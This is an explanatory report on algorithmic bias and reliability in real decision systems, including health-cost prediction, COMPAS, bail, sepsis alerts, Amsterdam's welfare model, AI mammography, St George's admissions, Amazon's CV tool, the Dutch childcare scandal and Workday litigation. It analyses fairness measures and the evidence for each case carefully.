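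The bias came from the label, because the developer had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' costs went on to average $35,541 and white patients' $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower, so any model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the costs are lower partly because poverty makes it harder to get care, even for people with insurance, and that patients' distrust and doctors' attitudes also play a part.

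To test other labels, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model had to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs come from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
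|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions was better at finding ill patients but worse at finding expensive ones. That loss might matter to an insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending, but for a programme meant to help people with complex needs, the model was both more accurate and less biased. It used the same records as before, so it could still score the same range of patients. This is good evidence against the stronger claim that removing a model's inherited bias always makes it less flexible.

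The product's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

That figure measures the scores, not whether anyone's health improved. The new label may also be biased, because a hospital can count a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the remaining bias is larger than it appears.

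Even with a better label, a model can't predict patients' health perfectly. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The best of the three new models reached only 26.7%, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

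### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Journalists obtained the county's scores through a public records request and looked up who was charged with a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, treating medium and high scores (5 to 10) as predictions of reoffending.

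| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe cited the last row, where a medium or high score means roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that it looks different to a defendant whom the software wrongly classed as a future criminal.

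Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as predictions of crime inflated the errors. But Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large gap in error rates remained when only the higher scores counted.

The data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders because they did not apply the same two-year cut-off to everyone. Correcting this lowers the share who reoffended in the full dataset from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers the figures in the last row of the table, which depend on the proportion of reoffenders. The second and third rows hardly change, because each covers either only reoffenders or only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

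### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that COMPAS could not provide together. The argument uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as high risk.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
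- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because a share PPV of all flags is correct and the rest are wrong. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders, (1−p)N, gives the false-positive rate:

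FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60% of flags are correct, it must flag 500 people altogether, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second group, only 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 others, which is 17% of the 700 who don't reoffend.

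To have the same false-positive rate of 17% in both groups, the tool would have to miss 74% of reoffenders in the first group instead of 40%, or have a lower PPV there. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or the tool makes no errors. A more accurate tool also narrows the gap in false-positive rates. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the rates would be 20% and 9%, a difference of 11 points instead of 23. Better data can therefore reduce this unfairness, even though it can't make every measure equal.

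The equation also explains a confusing argument in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. The response used the likelihood ratio, (1−FNR)/FPR, which is the factor by which a medium or high score multiplies the odds that a person will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that white defendants with such scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants, but its table shows that 59% of the white defendants and 63% of the Black defendants with these scores reoffended. The score raised the odds more for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with. When two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, their likelihood ratios must differ.

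Which measure matters most depends on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a high score a harsher penalty. Suppose a judge gives one year to defendants with low scores and three years to the rest. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended (2 years × (0.45 − 0.23) ≈ 0.44 years). If a high score brought help instead of punishment, as in the hospital's programme, being wrongly flagged would be an advantage.

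Both sides also treated people as having reoffended if, and only if, they were charged again. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is label bias. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that neither side's measure would stop a model from preserving this bias. A tool could satisfy either measure perfectly while predicting who will be caught rather than who will reoffend.

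### Bail and the missing outcomes

A judge deciding on bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges' decisions with those an algorithm would have made. They could observe crimes only by defendants the judges had released, so they could not directly check the algorithm when it would have released someone a judge jailed.

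Released defendants are an unreliable guide to how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved if released. Like the college's admissions officers, judges act on things that are not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom, so the people they jailed may have been riskier than their records suggest.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the nearly random way in which courts assigned cases to judges, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 people. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 commit a crime, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 do. Researchers can have the algorithm pick the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 900 and treat them as jailed. If 50 of those 100 committed crimes, 100 offenders remain among the other 800, so the algorithm has done better than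 the strict judge at the same release rate. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because all 900 people were released. But they can't learn anything from this comparison about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

In the researchers' simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may have aims other than reducing total crime, and an algorithm could seem to beat them by ignoring those aims, so the researchers also looked at race and at each type of crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

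This result is compatible with Chouldechova's equation, which rules out equality on every measure but doesn't rule out doing better than the judges. The size of the gains is less certain than their direction, because the simulation let the algorithm's ranking decide who went to jail, while a real judge can ignore the ranking.

### Correcting a model and correcting a person

The health score supports the argument that a biased model is easier to correct than a biased person. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to the choice of label, tried another label and measured the improvement. They conclude that "label biases are fixable" without any new statistical technique. Nobody can retrain a judge on different labels, and even measuring a single judge's bias is hard. Mullainathan, an economist who worked on both the health and the bail studies, describes a justice system in which judges differ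 widely in how they treat the same type of defendant and the same judge varies from day to day. A researcher can test a model by giving it the same file a thousand times with one detail changed, but can't test a judge this way because the judge would recognise the file.

The argument depends on someone being able to inspect the model, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so independent researchers usually have to study them from the outside. A single model can also apply its bias to millions of people, far more than one prejudiced judge could affect through their own cases.

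The effect of even a corrected score depends on how people use it. At the hospital, doctors could have offset the model's bias by enrolling patients who were sicker than their scores implied. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each level of the score would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, though administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

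Judges may add bias when they use a score. Green reviewed research on human oversight and concluded that people are generally poor at deciding when to override an algorithm. The review includes evidence from courts that judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. If so, a county could still jail people unfairly after removing all bias from its software.

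Some overrides may still be wise, because a judge can know about a defendant's new job or a threat to a witness. To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to compare the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who jails more people will usually see fewer crimes by released defendants, even if the extra people were chosen badly. If the judge's released defendants commit fewer crimes than the same number released by the algorithm, the judge is using information the algorithm lacks. If they commit more, the overrides are making the predictions worse.

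### Sepsis alarms in different hospitals

A score can also fail because the patients or record-keeping where it is used differ from those in its training data. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the medical records software that many US hospitals use, warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Early fluids and antibiotics reduce deaths, so a late or missing warning can be serious.

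Researchers often judge such models by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of the first version found AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

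Some of this variation may come from differences in hospitals' patients or in how researchers define sepsis, rather than from the model. How researchers count errors also matters, because the model produces new scores throughout a patient's stay. Suppose a patient without sepsis has 96 scores over four days, one of which triggers an alarm. Researchers who keep only each patient's highest score would count this patient as an error, while those who count every score separately would find that the model was right 95 times out of 96. Using the highest score can also count a warning as a success when it came after doctors had started treatment and was no longer useful.

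Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This suggests Epic has made the model less brittle, although the studies of the two versions used different hospitals and methods. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff received many false alarms.

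A model with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 16 of them along with 10% of everyone else. It raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about six in seven are false. The same model would have a much higher PPV on a ward where sepsis was common. The validation study recommends ways to silence unnecessary alerts, since staff have to deal with each one. It also recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test in two county emergency departments.

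### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications that needed further investigation, and tested it on recent applications before letting it affect anyone. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find more of the incorrect applications and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project. The city gave the journalists its code and documents, and ran tests for them on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to check whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

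Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which stated sex or ethnic background. Its training data came from past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. By contrast, staff flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. As in the bail records, the files contained outcomes mainly for people officials had already singled out.

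The city had to choose a definition of fairness. The table shows four measures for its first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who did not need investigation, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

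The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that it was unfair to Dutch ones, the same conflict as in COMPAS. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data were labeled as needing investigation. The city chose the second measure, the false-positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

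Officials then ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The staff's own decisions were biased differently. Staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

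To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Among applicants labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other applicants, it did the reverse. This weakened the association the model could learn between nationality, or a proxy for it, and being investigation-worthy.

On the city's earlier test applications, this removed most of the difference in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The City of Amsterdam stated in a public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. However, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also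 grew.

If groups have different base rates, no imperfect model can make all the measures equal across them, but a more accurate model can still reduce several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off between measures by calling it mathematically guaranteed. The reweighting had little chance of reducing several gaps at once because it added no information about who had made a mistake.

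From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It led mostly to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. In late November, the city announced that it was shelving the project. According to an account published by the Pulitzer Center, officials had followed emerging best practices and invested a vast amount of time and money.

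The threshold for flagging someone was probably too low because incorrect applications were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. This likely explains the excess of investigations. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, and three months may have been too short to measure every gap precisely.

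The bias shown by the city's chosen measure could also have switched from one group to the other without any change in how the model treated people. That measure, the share of a group wrongly flagged, equals the false-positive rate times the share of the group who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a model flags 20% of such people in both groups, and they make up 60% of one group and 40% of the other. It then wrongly flags 12% of the first group and 8% of the second. If those proportions reverse among next year's applicants, the shares wrongly flagged reverse too. This may not be what happened in Amsterdam, but the city could have checked by tracking several measures.

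The two attempts to remove bias also relied on different evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and diagnoses to check whether patients with equal scores were equally ill. Amsterdam had caseworkers' opinions about who deserved investigation, and it changed how much each opinion counted without checking whether it was right. The Amsterdam pilot is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a correction tested only on old data than against correcting bias in general.

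### A randomised trial of breast screening

Because Smart Check completely replaced the old selection process during its pilot, the city could no longer compare the two on the same intake. A randomised trial makes such a comparison possible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI. The groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

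In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and helped them look for signs of cancer. Unlike the bail simulation, the trial tested people working with software. Random assignment also made the groups comparable on characteristics that nobody had recorded.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists also had less reading to do. The AI system detected more cases without a higher rate of false alarms, which Smart Check had failed to do for welfare applications.

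Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a better measure of what screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI was no worse than two radiologists by this measure, and it found that AI was no worse. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers with AI, but this comparison involves even fewer cases.

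The improvement in detection was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, according to epocrates. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so a system could do well on average by finding the easy cancers and missing the rest. The results are evidence against a large failure of that kind, but weaker evidence that the software works equally well in every subgroup, because dividing 175 interval cancers by age or density leaves few in each category. They also can't show whether it works equally well for women of different ethnic backgrounds, or in countries whose patients and scanners differ from Sweden's.

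## Individual systems reconstructed from documents and court filings

The Swedish trial could measure what AI did for breast screening without examining how the software worked. To find out how a fault got into a system, investigators need other evidence, such as code, internal memos or the memories of people who built it. They have such evidence for only a few systems, and its quality varies. One of the clearest and oldest cases closely resembles the imaginary college.

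### St George's Hospital Medical School

*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that St George's, a medical school in London, had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. The school interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed, so most rejections were based on the written application alone. Geoffrey Franglen, who assessed applications there, wrote a program to do this initial screening, aiming to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the program and the assessors graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

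Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match, according to the Commission for Racial Equality in the official investigation, quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025). Franglen wrote the factors into the code by hand, including one negative weight for women and another for applicants classed as "non-Caucasian". The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

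A person, rather than an algorithm, fitted the program's weights, and the program was about as flexible as a points table. Some later accounts still make it sound like modern machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the old admission files as training data that showed the program which characteristics went with admission. The case is good evidence that a system built to imitate biased decisions will reproduce the bias, even when a person does the fitting. It can't show that flexibility brings bias, because the program had little flexibility.

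The fault came to light almost by accident in November 1986, when Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode* that Evans agreed to enter one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When Evans changed the same applicant to a non-Caucasian woman, the score became 37, which meant rejection. This was a paired test on the live system. The 18-point difference fits the commission's figures as IEEE Spectrum reports them: 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. IEEE Spectrum describes these as deductions, but in Collier's account a higher score was worse, so the program probably added them.

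Other people at the school already knew about the problem. Evans had raised it in 1984, and a manager had replied that such matters should stay confidential. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it, and Collier writes that the committee saw nothing wrong. When colleagues questioned the rules, Franglen told them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

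The commission estimated that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. That is 3% of decisions, or 6% if interviewing those 60 would have displaced 60 others. A program without the two weights could therefore have agreed with the assessors nearly as often, so a high rate of agreement was poor evidence that the program was fair. Such a program would also have saved the school almost as much time.

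The overall match of 90 to 95% is also poor evidence for Lowry and Macpherson's claim, made in partial defence of the school, that the program added no new bias and merely reflected what was there. The commission likewise concluded that the program replicated the selectors' discrimination. But the match is too coarse to show whether the 15-point penalty reflected the size of the selectors' prejudice or was twice as large as it should have been. Franglen replied "It used to be worse" when Collier confronted him, which suggests that the penalty had changed at least once.

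The commission found that the school had broken the law but chose not to serve a formal notice. In UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), a minister told the House of Commons that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures. The school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. The commission also recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, because schools could not compare acceptance rates between groups without that information.

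### Amazon's CV-ranking tool

An algorithm did find the weights in Amazon's recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on interviews with five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. They trained the models on CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. Each model recognised about 50,000 terms, and the tool gave candidates one to five stars.

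By 2015 the company had realised that the tool did not rate men and women neutrally for technical jobs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. It learned to give little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

Dastin attributes the bias to the shortage of women among past applicants, but that shortage alone does not explain it. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply and the company hires 10% of each group. A model that predicts who gets hired will learn the same rate for both, however few women there are. It would learn to penalise the word "women's" if the company had hired a smaller share of the women, which would be label bias if they were as able as the men. It could also do so if the engineers had rewarded CVs for resembling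 the typical CV on file, because the word would be rare in those CVs. Dastin does not make clear what the model was trained to predict, and the right fix depends on that. New labels would help in the first case, but in the second the team would need to train the model to predict something else.

Amazon's engineers removed the effect of the terms they had found, but Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The theory of proxies predicts this risk when 50,000 terms are available. Fortune (2018) reported that the team had decided it was impossible to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate, whereas Dastin's original report describes only a risk that the engineers couldn't rule out. If they had established that it was impossible, that would be important evidence for the stronger claim that nobody can remove a fault without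 giving up flexibility.

Besides being biased, the tool was bad at judging talent. It often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Dastin's sources blamed the data. Chance patterns may also have contributed, because about 2,500 of 50,000 terms with no real connection to success would still pass an ordinary 5% test of statistical significance. Paired tests of recent language models, several of which slightly favour women, suggest that software can read CVs without penalising women.

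Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is unknown whether any woman lost a job because of the tool. The company kept a much reduced version for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles, and one source said that a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity. The evidence for the bias consists of statements by anonymous insiders. They agree on specific details but, unlike the commission at St George's, outsiders have no code or test results to check them against.

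### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax authorities' risk model did reach the public and became part of a much larger scandal. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the authorities penalised families on a mere suspicion of fraud and pushed tens of thousands into poverty with enormous debts. Many had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities. Some victims killed themselves, and more than a thousand children went into foster care.

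Between 2013 and the end of 2019, the authorities ran the model every month on draft decisions about rent and childcare benefits, according to an analysis published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service. The model estimated the risk that each draft contained an error, but did not automatically decide who was entitled to a benefit. Staff checked the highest-scoring drafts by hand and held back payment until they had finished.

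A minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, says that data analysts and enforcement staff drew on past experience to choose which indicators to offer the model in the childcare benefits case. The model repeatedly recalculated which indicators and cut-offs to use, and gave them different weights over time. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so staff chose to include nationality and the model calculated how much it counted. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that discrimination was central to the model's design from the start.

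After Parliament asked for the model to be made public, officials analysed which people it had selected. The table shows some of the childcare benefit figures from Officiële bekendmakingen's *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

| Characteristic | Comparison group | Selected for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant has a partner | 86% | 23% |
| Amount of social assistance | €123 | €1,172 |
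| Child registered at the applicant's address | 99% | 91% |
| Applicant's age when the oldest child was born | 33 | 35 |

People without a partner made up 77% of the selected group and only 14% of the comparison group. According to an April 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, people without Dutch nationality were also overrepresented, and nobody reached the highest risk category on one indicator alone. These figures don't show whether the model overestimated these groups' risk, because single parents on low incomes, for example, may have made more mistakes on complicated forms. To find out, officials would have had to check a random sample of applications as thoroughly as the selected ones.

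According to a document from the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax authorities received a fine in December 2021. The 2022 analysis found that a second indicator, named after age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect, so deleting nationality alone would have left some of the discrimination in place.

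Much of the harm came from officials treating a high score as evidence of fraud, which the model was not designed to measure. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines it in the glossary as a model that scored applications for the risk of *inaccuracy*. An application could be inaccurate because a parent had wrongly estimated next year's income or because the applicant was committing fraud, so even a perfect forecast of errors would not have told officials which families were dishonest.

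The model's bias affected who faced the penalties, but officials and the rules they applied determined how severe the penalties were. If the authorities had chosen applications by lottery and kept the same penalties, they would have ruined a different set of families. If they had responded to a high score by phoning the applicant and correcting the form, a biased selection would still have delayed some people's payments unfairly, but it would not have created crushing debts. To divide the blame more exactly, investigators would need to know how many of the ruined families the model had selected and how many came under suspicion in other ways. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) reports that officials also used the scores beyond the monthly checks, in several pilots.

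### Britain's benefit checks

The Dutch authorities could truthfully have said that no model rejected anyone's claim. A recent British answer does not rule out a similar arrangement. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023. He also asked what proportion of these referrals investigators had upheld and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age, sex or race.

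In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", but it gave none of the rates. Because of the word "directly", the answer would still be true if a model ranked claims and a member of staff then decided which to refer. The department also said it was extending its reviews of Universal Credit claims "at risk of being incorrect", but did not say how it identifies them.

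The rest of the answer reports that benefit fraud had fallen to 2.2%, from a peak of 3.0% in the year ending in 2022, and that the department planned to add up to 3,000 counter-fraud staff. The fall in total fraud doesn't show whether the department checks some groups more often than their error rates justify. To find out, the public would need the figures that Spencer asked for, with reviews counted as well as fraud investigations. The answer doesn't show that a British model is biased, or include the data needed to check.

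### Mobley v. Workday

American courts can force a company to hand over information that a parliamentary question doesn't obtain, but the process is slow. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that companies using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his applying (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). He wants to bring the case on behalf of other applicants too.

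In June 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss most of the claims against Workday. The company had argued that California's discrimination laws don't cover people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the laws could apply because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that Workday's software flags people through proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but the claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remained.

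At this stage, a judge asks whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so this ruling is not a finding that Workday discriminated. The company denies wrongdoing, and The Spokesman-Review's August headline, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026), still attributed the bias claim to the lawsuit.

Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if that were completely accurate, it would not answer the claim about employment gaps, because a gap can look like information about qualifications and also reveal a long illness. Workday also doesn't identify the training data in that statement. If it fitted a model to recruiters' past choices, the model could have inherited their habits, as the program at St George's did. If the tool compares CVs with an employer's list of requirements,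 a fault might be in the list.

A rejection within minutes suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show that a learned model made the decision, because a simple rule that excludes anyone without a certain licence works just as quickly. Court filings in the case say that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools during the relevant period. A fault could therefore affect many people, but the figure doesn't show how many of the rejections an algorithm made or influenced.

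If experts get to examine the records in the case, they will also have to decide whether to group them by employer. Opposite biases at two employers could cancel out in the combined results, as GPT-3.5's penalty for Black men and bonus for Black women nearly did. Similarly, according to Stanford research that Sellers cites, a hiring tool can pass an audit overall while systematically screening some people out.

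### South Africa's grant checks

Automated systems can also exclude people without learning from past decisions. South Africa launched its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays 370 rand (about $23) a month, almost 50% below the country's food poverty line. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes how the government automatically checked applicants' bank accounts and official databases. Regulations introduced in 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated the automated verdict as definitive.

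The test that Gaffley criticises most clearly is a fixed rule, although he treats the case as a warning about AI. One criterion for whether an applicant had an income was whether they had received any bank deposit, including a short-term loan or money they were holding for somebody else. The rule gave the same answer for every applicant with a deposit, and its errors did not depend on biased training data.

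This rule was rigid in the same way as the points table in the college example. A caseworker could have asked where the money came from, but an applicant who wanted to appeal had to use another online form. A model trained on enough past cases in which caseworkers had investigated deposits might have done better than the rule. It could have learned, for instance, that a sum which leaves the account the same day is rarely income. But it might also have learned, from the same cases, caseworkers' suspicions about people from certain neighbourhoods. The flexibility would have been worth having, but the government would have had to check the model for such bias.

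The grant reached 16 million people at first and 5.6 million by 2022, out of a target group that the government put at 18.3 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process. The figures don't show how many of the excluded people were entitled to the money, because the regulations changed and some people's circumstances will have changed too.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the system in court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set a hearing for August 2026. The judges could identify the checks and strike them down because the government had written them into regulations. If a penalty were spread across 50,000 learned weights, somebody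 would have to find it before a court could strike it down.

### Which systems get investigated

Case reports can't show how common such faults are, because people seldom investigate a system that seems to work. Suppose 1,000 organisations use screening models and 100 of the models have a serious bias. If investigators examine 20% of the biased models and 1% of the others, they will report on 20 biased models and nine others. About 69% of the investigated models will be biased, compared with 10% of all models. This is selection bias of the kind that Meng described, and collecting more case reports chosen this way would not reduce it.

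St George's shows that the best-documented systems may not be the most biased. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing. The comparison is rough, since nobody knew how many people with such names had applied to each school. But St George's may well have been less biased than schools whose selectors never recorded their preferences, and the commission could prove its case against St George's because Franglen had written the penalties down.

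The type of fault also affects whether it becomes public. Women, older workers and people without Dutch nationality can recognise a shared grievance and have a legal way to pursue it. A model that mishandles applicants with an unusual combination of qualifications harms people who don't know each other and have no reason to suspect a pattern, so court filings probably underrepresent this kind of brittleness.

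Systems that work well leave even fewer documents, because applicants who are treated fairly don't write to regulators and companies have commercial reasons to keep the details of a working tool private. Amsterdam, which voluntarily opened its welfare model to Lighthouse Reports, is a rare exception. To estimate how often learned systems inherit bias, researchers would need access to a random sample of those in use, including ones that no one has complained about.
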